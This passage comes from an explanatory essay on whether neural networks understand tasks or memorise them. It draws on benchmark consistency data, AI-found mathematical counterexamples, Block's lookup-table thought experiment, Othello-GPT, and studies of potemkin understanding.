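The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged only 86% when all 16 tries had to be right. Part of this drop is expected, because more tries give a model more chances to make a mistake. If GPT-6.2 Astra made its mistakes independently, it would get all 16 tries right only 70% of the time. It did better than that because nearly all its mistakes were on a few questions that it repeatedly got wrong.

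The high scores on a single attempt are evidence against pure memorisation. The questions were new, and 16 of the 18 models came out after Kelly and colleagues had finished collecting the questions. The best models also did about as well on the variants as on the original questions.

The mistakes don't look like those of models with no rule at all, either. A model that couldn't count would fail every counting question in a family. But among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any wrong answer had mistakes on only one of the four questions. Different models often failed the same one. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. It produced 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three questions produced 11 altogether. Something about that question evidently fell outside what the models had learned, even though its logic was the same.

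About 73% of the wrong answers were errors in reading an image, such as a miscount or a misjudged direction. Another 8% showed the clearest sign of memorisation, because the model answered the well-known version of a puzzle whose details had changed, or accepted a false premise. These were about 440 of the nearly 59,000 answers in total, or less than 1%. The count depends on how another language model sorted the mistakes, and only some of the questions would have exposed this kind of error.

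Longer written reasoning helped much more on text than on images. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less, its score for getting whole families right fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks. The model seems to have a method for the mathematical and symbolic tasks that it can apply reliably only with enough written reasoning.

Kelly and colleagues selected these questions because at least one model from an earlier panel had failed them, so error rates on everyday questions are probably lower. People got 90.8% of the original questions right, and nobody measured how consistent they were across repeats and variants. A few wrong answers therefore don't prove that a model lacks the rule.

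### Problems whose answers nobody had

The best evidence against the view that models only store their training data comes from problems that were unsolved when the model was trained, such as the invariant subspace problem. A Hilbert space is a space, possibly with infinitely many dimensions, in which lengths and angles are defined. A bounded linear operator is a linear map that stretches every vector by at most some fixed factor. The problem is whether every such operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a closed subspace, other than the zero subspace and the whole space, that it maps into itself.

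On December 2, 2026, Anthropic released a paper with a counterexample, an operator with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace, found by an internal version of its model Claude. The release included a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes how the group Go Check Yourself independently rebuilt this proof and ran it through three proof checkers, all of which accepted it. The group also confirmed that the formal statement is about Hilbert spaces, because mathematicians had found counterexamples in the more general Banach spaces in the 1980s and a model could have repeated one of those.

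The literature didn't contain the answer. *Universal operators on Banach spaces* (2026), a paper from the month before, still lists the problem as open. *On the invariant subspace problem in Hilbert spaces* (Enflo, 2023) and another preprint from the same year claimed the opposite answer, that every operator has an invariant subspace. A model that repeated what it had read would have called the problem open or given the wrong answer.

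The evidence is the construction and its proof, which takes up more than 3,700 lines of Lean, because the chance of producing a valid construction and proof by luck is negligible. The answer "no" alone would prove little, since a coin toss gets a yes-or-no question right half the time.

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, was disproved in a similar way. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map built from polynomials stretches volume near each point. The conjecture says that if the determinant is the same everywhere and isn't zero, another polynomial map reverses the first one. According to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable 5 found a map of three-dimensional space that meets the condition but can't be reversed. The map was short enough to announce in a 216-character message.

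The solution to a new problem can include old results. The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that certain zeros of the zeta function lie on the same line. Claude raised the share of these zeros proven to lie on it from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Anthropic by combining several published results. A proof of the whole hypothesis in November 2026 has since made this bound obsolete. The model may well have stored the earlier results, but it can't have stored the 67.2% bound, because combining those results took a correct argument that nobody had written down.

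These successes show that the models can do more than return stored answers. The same models may still have memorised answers to published tests, since a network can both learn a rule and memorise examples. The successes are also weak evidence of reliability, because a mathematical discovery needs only one successful attempt. If a model finds a valid proof in one attempt out of 1,000 on average, and a proof checker rejects the failures, it has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one valid proof in 5,000 attempts. Its chance of getting 16 attempts in a row right is only $10^{-48}$. We can't infer from a published proof alone how often the model would be right on the next problem, because we don't know how many attempts failed or how many other problems it tried without success.

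## What it takes to say that a network has understood

People readily say that a network has understood the mathematics when it finds a new proof, and that a network which reproduces its training data has understood nothing. Many such claims rest on two short arguments, both of which look weaker once their premises are explicit.

### A perfect fit

The negative argument starts from the random-label experiments:

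1. A network can fit random labels as perfectly as true ones.
2. Random labels offer nothing to understand.
3. Therefore a perfect fit is no evidence of understanding.

Premise 1 holds for large image classifiers but not for networks too small to store their training set. Premise 2 holds for the relation between inputs and labels, though a network trained on random labels can still learn something about the photos themselves.

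Whether zero training error is evidence of understanding depends on whether networks without understanding can memorise the training set. Suppose that 100 networks have understood a task, 100 haven't, and all 200 reach zero training error. Learning that one of them has zero training error leaves the chance that it has understood at 50%. If the networks are so small that only one of the 100 without understanding can fit the data, while all 100 with understanding still do, the same observation raises the chance to 100/101, or about 99%.

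### Right answers on fresh cases

The positive argument is about test error:

1. The network is right on fresh cases.
2. Only something that holds the rule could be right on fresh cases.
3. Therefore the network has understood.

Researchers can establish premise 1 if they chose the training data, but it is often uncertain for language models. Premise 2 is false for any task where a shortcut, a near-copy or a set of rough heuristics gives the right answer.

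For the parity of a 13 by 13 grid, premise 2 is nearly true, because a picture's label can't be predicted from similar pictures or from only some of its squares. The probability of getting 1,000 fresh pictures right by guessing is $2^{-1000}$. But 1,000 random pictures will almost certainly all have between 55 and 115 black squares, so a network that fails on nearly blank grids could still get a perfect score.

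The argument also relies on the unstated premise that whatever holds the rule has understood it. If "holding the rule" only means giving the right answer to every input, this premise has a famous counterexample.

### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that can hold an hour's typed conversation on any subject. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of that length in which one side's replies are sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each further sentence, it does the same with the conversations that begin with everything typed so far.

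Block argued against the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. His machine has that capacity, but he says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking in advance. He compares it to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones's moves are brilliant, but they are not evidence that he is brilliant, because he copied them.

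The machine shows that answering every possible question correctly doesn't logically guarantee understanding. Strictly speaking, it isn't a counterexample to the argument from fresh cases, because it has stored every case, so none is fresh to it.

Block's machine is imaginary, but a small version for addition modulo 113 is easy to build. Storing all 12,769 answers takes about 87,000 bits. A network with about 24,000 weights could hold them at the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured.

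### The reply from size

A full table for the parity task needs $2^{169}$ entries, or about $7.5 \times 10^{50}$, which is more than the roughly $10^{50}$ atoms in the Earth. At 3.6 bits per weight, a network with a trillion weights could store at most 3.6 trillion one-bit answers, even if it needed no space to record which picture each answer belongs to. Those answers would raise its accuracy on random pictures above 50% by less than one part in $10^{38}$. A network that gets 1,000 fresh pictures right therefore can't be using a table.

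Block considered the same objection to his own machine. He supposed that there are $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which gives $10^{1500}$ possible conversations. He replied that the size of this number doesn't matter, because one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute the definition of intelligence he was attacking.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber later examined the physical limits on memorizing machines in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014). According to his summary, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), the limits on storing and transmitting information would prevent such a machine from keeping up a conversation for more than a few seconds.

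Block is right that understanding cannot be defined by behaviour alone, since a lookup table could in principle produce the same behaviour. But a trained network is a physical object with limited capacity. A lookup table for the parity of long bit strings would be too large to fit in the network, so a network that gets parity right on all such strings cannot be using one. This argument fails for addition modulo 113, because the full table has only 12,769 entries and fits easily.

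Part of Block's argument still holds when the table is too big. His main claim was that it matters how a machine produces its answers, and anyone who rules out a table because of its size is already reasoning about that. He makes the same reply to a proposal to define intelligence as giving sensible answers without an exponentially growing search.

A network that doesn't use a lookup table could still be using many other methods. Block describes a second machine, which imitates a person by calculating the path of every particle in that person's body. It keeps solving the same equations, so it doesn't need more memory for a longer conversation. Block thinks it isn't intelligent either, though he admits that this needs more argument. He also suggests that a modest number of stored conversations plus a set of tricks might do as well as most people, who get bored and lose track of the conversation.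 Language models that solve arithmetic problems with many rough heuristics are closer to this hybrid than to his original machine.

In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Ben-Yami disputes the conclusion Block draws from his machine, arguing that the machine's use of language reveals that it isn't intelligent, whatever goes on inside it. That reply may work for conversation, but it doesn't work for modular addition, because a complete table gives the same answers as a network that adds.

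### Judging by answers alone

On the simplest account, a network has understood a task if it does well on new cases. This is close to Valiant's criterion for learning a concept. The account is easy to test, and it doesn't penalise a network for working differently from a human brain.

Looking inside a network needn't be unfair in that way either. Block agrees that Martians with a psychology very different from ours could be intelligent. He claims only that a system isn't intelligent if it works in certain ways, such as by looking up stored conversations.

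The behavioural account is too lenient when it accepts lookup tables and shortcuts, but it can also be too strict, since a paralysed person may understand a question without being able to answer it. Block therefore suggests that anyone who defines intelligence by behaviour should define it as a capacity, meaning what a system would do if certain internal conditions were right. This helps with the networks that learned modular addition despite wrong labels, which answered badly until Liu and Lu filtered out the stored exceptions. But the definition has to limit which internal changes count, because if any change to the weights were allowed, an untrained network would already have every capacity that training could give it.

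### A model inside the network

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* sets four conditions for a system to understand a property of a subject. The system must contain a model of part of the subject. The model must track the property without memorising it. Fixed "bridge principles" must connect the model to the subject, for example by making one symbol stand for the number 57 and taking the highest score as the answer. The system itself must be able to use the model to work out the property, at least approximately.

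The paper offers two tests for memorisation. The first changes features that shouldn't matter and checks whether the answers stay right. The second checks whether the description of what the network has learned grows in proportion to the number of training examples. A table of sums grows this way, so it counts as memorisation under the second test, even if it contains every answer.

The investigator has to decide which features shouldn't matter, and the paper accepts that this choice depends on the investigator's interests. The choice is easy when the rule is familiar, but for a task like recognising cats, it may require already knowing much of the rule.

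It can also be unclear what counts as part of the system. In one example from the paper, a network with 4,481 weights learned a function whose zero points form a ring-shaped surface. The paper says the system understands that the surface has exactly one hole, but a separate program extracted the surface and a further calculation found the number of holes. The paper treats the extraction program as part of the system in one passage and as the investigator's tool in another. If the program is only a tool, the system can't work out the number of holes and fails the fourth condition.

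Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, also look inside the network, but distinguish three levels of understanding. At the conceptual level, a model has an internal feature that responds to many descriptions of the same thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. At the "state-of-the-world" level, it connects such features into facts or keeps track of a changing situation. At the principled level, it has a compact mechanism that computes the answers to a class of questions. Their main example of principled understanding is the network that adds modulo 113 by rotation.

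Their best example of the middle level is Othello-GPT, a language model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without being given the board or the rules. Researchers trained a small second network to predict the state of each square from the model's internal activity, with an error as low as 1.7%. When they changed that activity to represent a different board, the model switched to moves that were legal on the new board.

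The experiment shows that Othello-GPT uses an internal board, but whether that amounts to understanding depends on the account one accepts. A sceptic might say that one can also find the jet stream in the numbers of a climate model, which nobody credits with understanding it. Beckmann and Queloz reply that the Othello board has a simple form inside Othello-GPT and that the model relies on it to choose moves. The second point is stronger but not decisive, because altering the jet stream in a climate model would change its forecasts too.

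Beckmann and Queloz also describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel. In one of their examples, a model has a mechanism that handles the logical form of an argument, but other mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can override it. The model is then less likely to accept a valid argument if the premises are absurd. On their view, good answers alone can't show whether a model relies on a unifying principle or on many heuristics. Because a model's mechanisms may be at different levels, it is hard to judge the model as a whole.

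Some of the disagreement is only about words. Nwadike and colleagues class grokking as "comprehension", which they rank below reasoning because it doesn't involve a step-by-step search. Beckmann and Queloz put the same network at their highest level of understanding.

### Explaining a concept and using it

A person who can define a haiku can usually recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that exams rely on links of this kind, which may not hold for language models. Let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation of a concept, and $F_h$ the set of all interpretations that people might have, right or wrong. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions $S$ for which

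$$f \in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f = f^*$$

Keystone questions are chosen so that a person who answers them all correctly must have understood the concept. A model that can misunderstand the concept in ways people don't can also answer them all correctly and still be wrong on other questions, which Mancoridis and colleagues call potemkin understanding.

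In the parity task, for example, suppose that people's only mistake is to count the wrong set of squares. The 169 pictures with a single black square are then a keystone, because each one shows whether a person counts its black square. The correct answer to all of them is "odd", so a network that answers "odd" to every picture would pass this exam but have an error of 50% on random pictures.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven language models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. On concepts they had defined correctly, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. When asked whether something was an example of the concept, they were wrong about 27.5% of the time (a failure score of 0.55, where 1 means guessing).

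The models' answers were sometimes inconsistent as well. When the models were asked whether their own examples fitted the concept, GPT-4o's answers were inconsistent about 32% of the time and o3-mini's about 1.5%. Such a wide spread means that this kind of incoherence can't be inherent to language models. All the models in the study are now old, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current ones.

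One objection is that defining a concept is too easy to serve as a keystone. Mancoridis and colleagues tried adding correctly classified examples to the definition, but this only modestly improved how well the keystone predicted success on further questions. A more serious gap is that they give examples of mistakes that people who can define these concepts wouldn't make, but didn't measure how often such people fail the same tasks.

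Explaining also can't be necessary for understanding in general. A physicist can catch a ball without writing down its equation of motion, and a network that outputs only numbers can't explain anything. One can instead check whether such a network's answers agree with each other. On the parity task, changing the colour of one square should always change the answer. A network that passes this test for every picture and every square computes either parity or its opposite, because one can turn any picture into any other by changing one square at a time. If it computes the opposite, its answers are consistent but all wrong. Comparing a single answer with its correct label shows which of the two it computes.

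### Four accounts applied to the same networks

Here are the results for three trained networks and the complete table of sums:

| Account | Learned modular addition | Memorised parity | Addition rule under fitted noise | Complete table of sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers on new cases | Yes | No | Mostly no | No new cases to test |
| Internal model that the system uses | Yes | No | Not without the filter | No |
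| Levels read from mechanisms | Principled | None found | Principled, but drowned out | None |
| Consistent use | Yes | No | No | Yes |

By all of these accounts, the network that learned modular addition understood it and the one that memorised parity did not. The parity network's test error alone wouldn't justify that conclusion, since a network can learn a rule and still give wrong answers, but the gradient contained practically no information about which rule was correct.

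The accounts disagree about a network that has fitted noise, because the rule is in its weights but doesn't control its answers. Under the fourth condition of *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, an analysis that only an investigator carries out doesn't count as the system's own ability, so the network as trained hasn't understood addition. If someone built Liu and Lu's filter into it permanently, the combined system would qualify. With Beckmann and Queloz's approach, we can say that one mechanism has the principle but others overwhelm it. This describes the case better than a plain "no" because it explains why deleting weights improves the answers.

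The complete table divides them for the opposite reason, because it gives perfect answers without using a method. Anyone who thinks the table hasn't understood addition has to judge understanding by more than answers.

### Degrees and ranges

Understanding seems to come in degrees. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* holds that a system understands more if its model is more compact and stays accurate under a wider range of changes. The paper's example is the planets. Tycho Brahe could predict where Mars would be by interpolating between his observations. Kepler derived the positions from an ellipse, and Newton derived the ellipse from a law of force.

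The paper also describes two systems fitted to Brahe's observations of Mars. One learned curves of sky position against date. The other could adjust only the parameters of a Keplerian orbit, and found an eccentricity of about 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093. This second system had the better model, but mostly because its designer had supplied the ellipse. How much a system understands can therefore differ from how much it learned in training.

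In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2025) found that networks that judge whether two inputs are the same fall on a spectrum from "perceptual" to "conceptual". They placed each network using three signs: whether it had formed internal representations of sameness and difference, how many training symbols it needed, and whether irrelevant details such as input length affected it. Networks with the same architecture fell at different points, depending on how much their internal representations changed during training. The three signs always appeared together in these networks, but they need not in others.

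Tong and Pehlevan also built a solution by hand, with only four hidden units. For inputs $z$ and $z'$, let $s$ and $s'$ be the sums of their numbers. The network answers "same" if

$$|s + s'| - \rho\,|s - s'| > 0$$

where $\rho$ is a positive constant. If the inputs are identical, the second term vanishes and the answer is right. If they are different random inputs, the answer is right with probability $\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\rho$, which is 93.7% for $\rho = 10$ and 99.4% for $\rho = 100$. This network has a compact method that applies to every input, but it isn't quite the rule, because two different inputs can have nearly the same sum. A network can thus have most of a concept without having memorised anything.

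A single scale of understanding would still be misleading, because a network's performance depends on which inputs it is tested on. A claim that a network has understood something therefore needs to specify a range of inputs. The network that adds modulo 113 is right on every pair of numbers it can receive, but it can't add modulo 114 and has no symbol for 113. It has understood addition modulo 113 but not arithmetic in general. People's understanding has limits too. A physicist who catches balls easily on Earth would probably miss them on the Moon, and Newton's laws fail near the speed of light.

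If the range of cases used to judge understanding can be arbitrarily narrow, any network that has memorised its training set would count as understanding it. The range must therefore include cases whose answers the network hasn't stored. For parity, almost any random sample of pictures meets this requirement. For addition modulo 113, one also needs evidence about the network's training data or its internal method.
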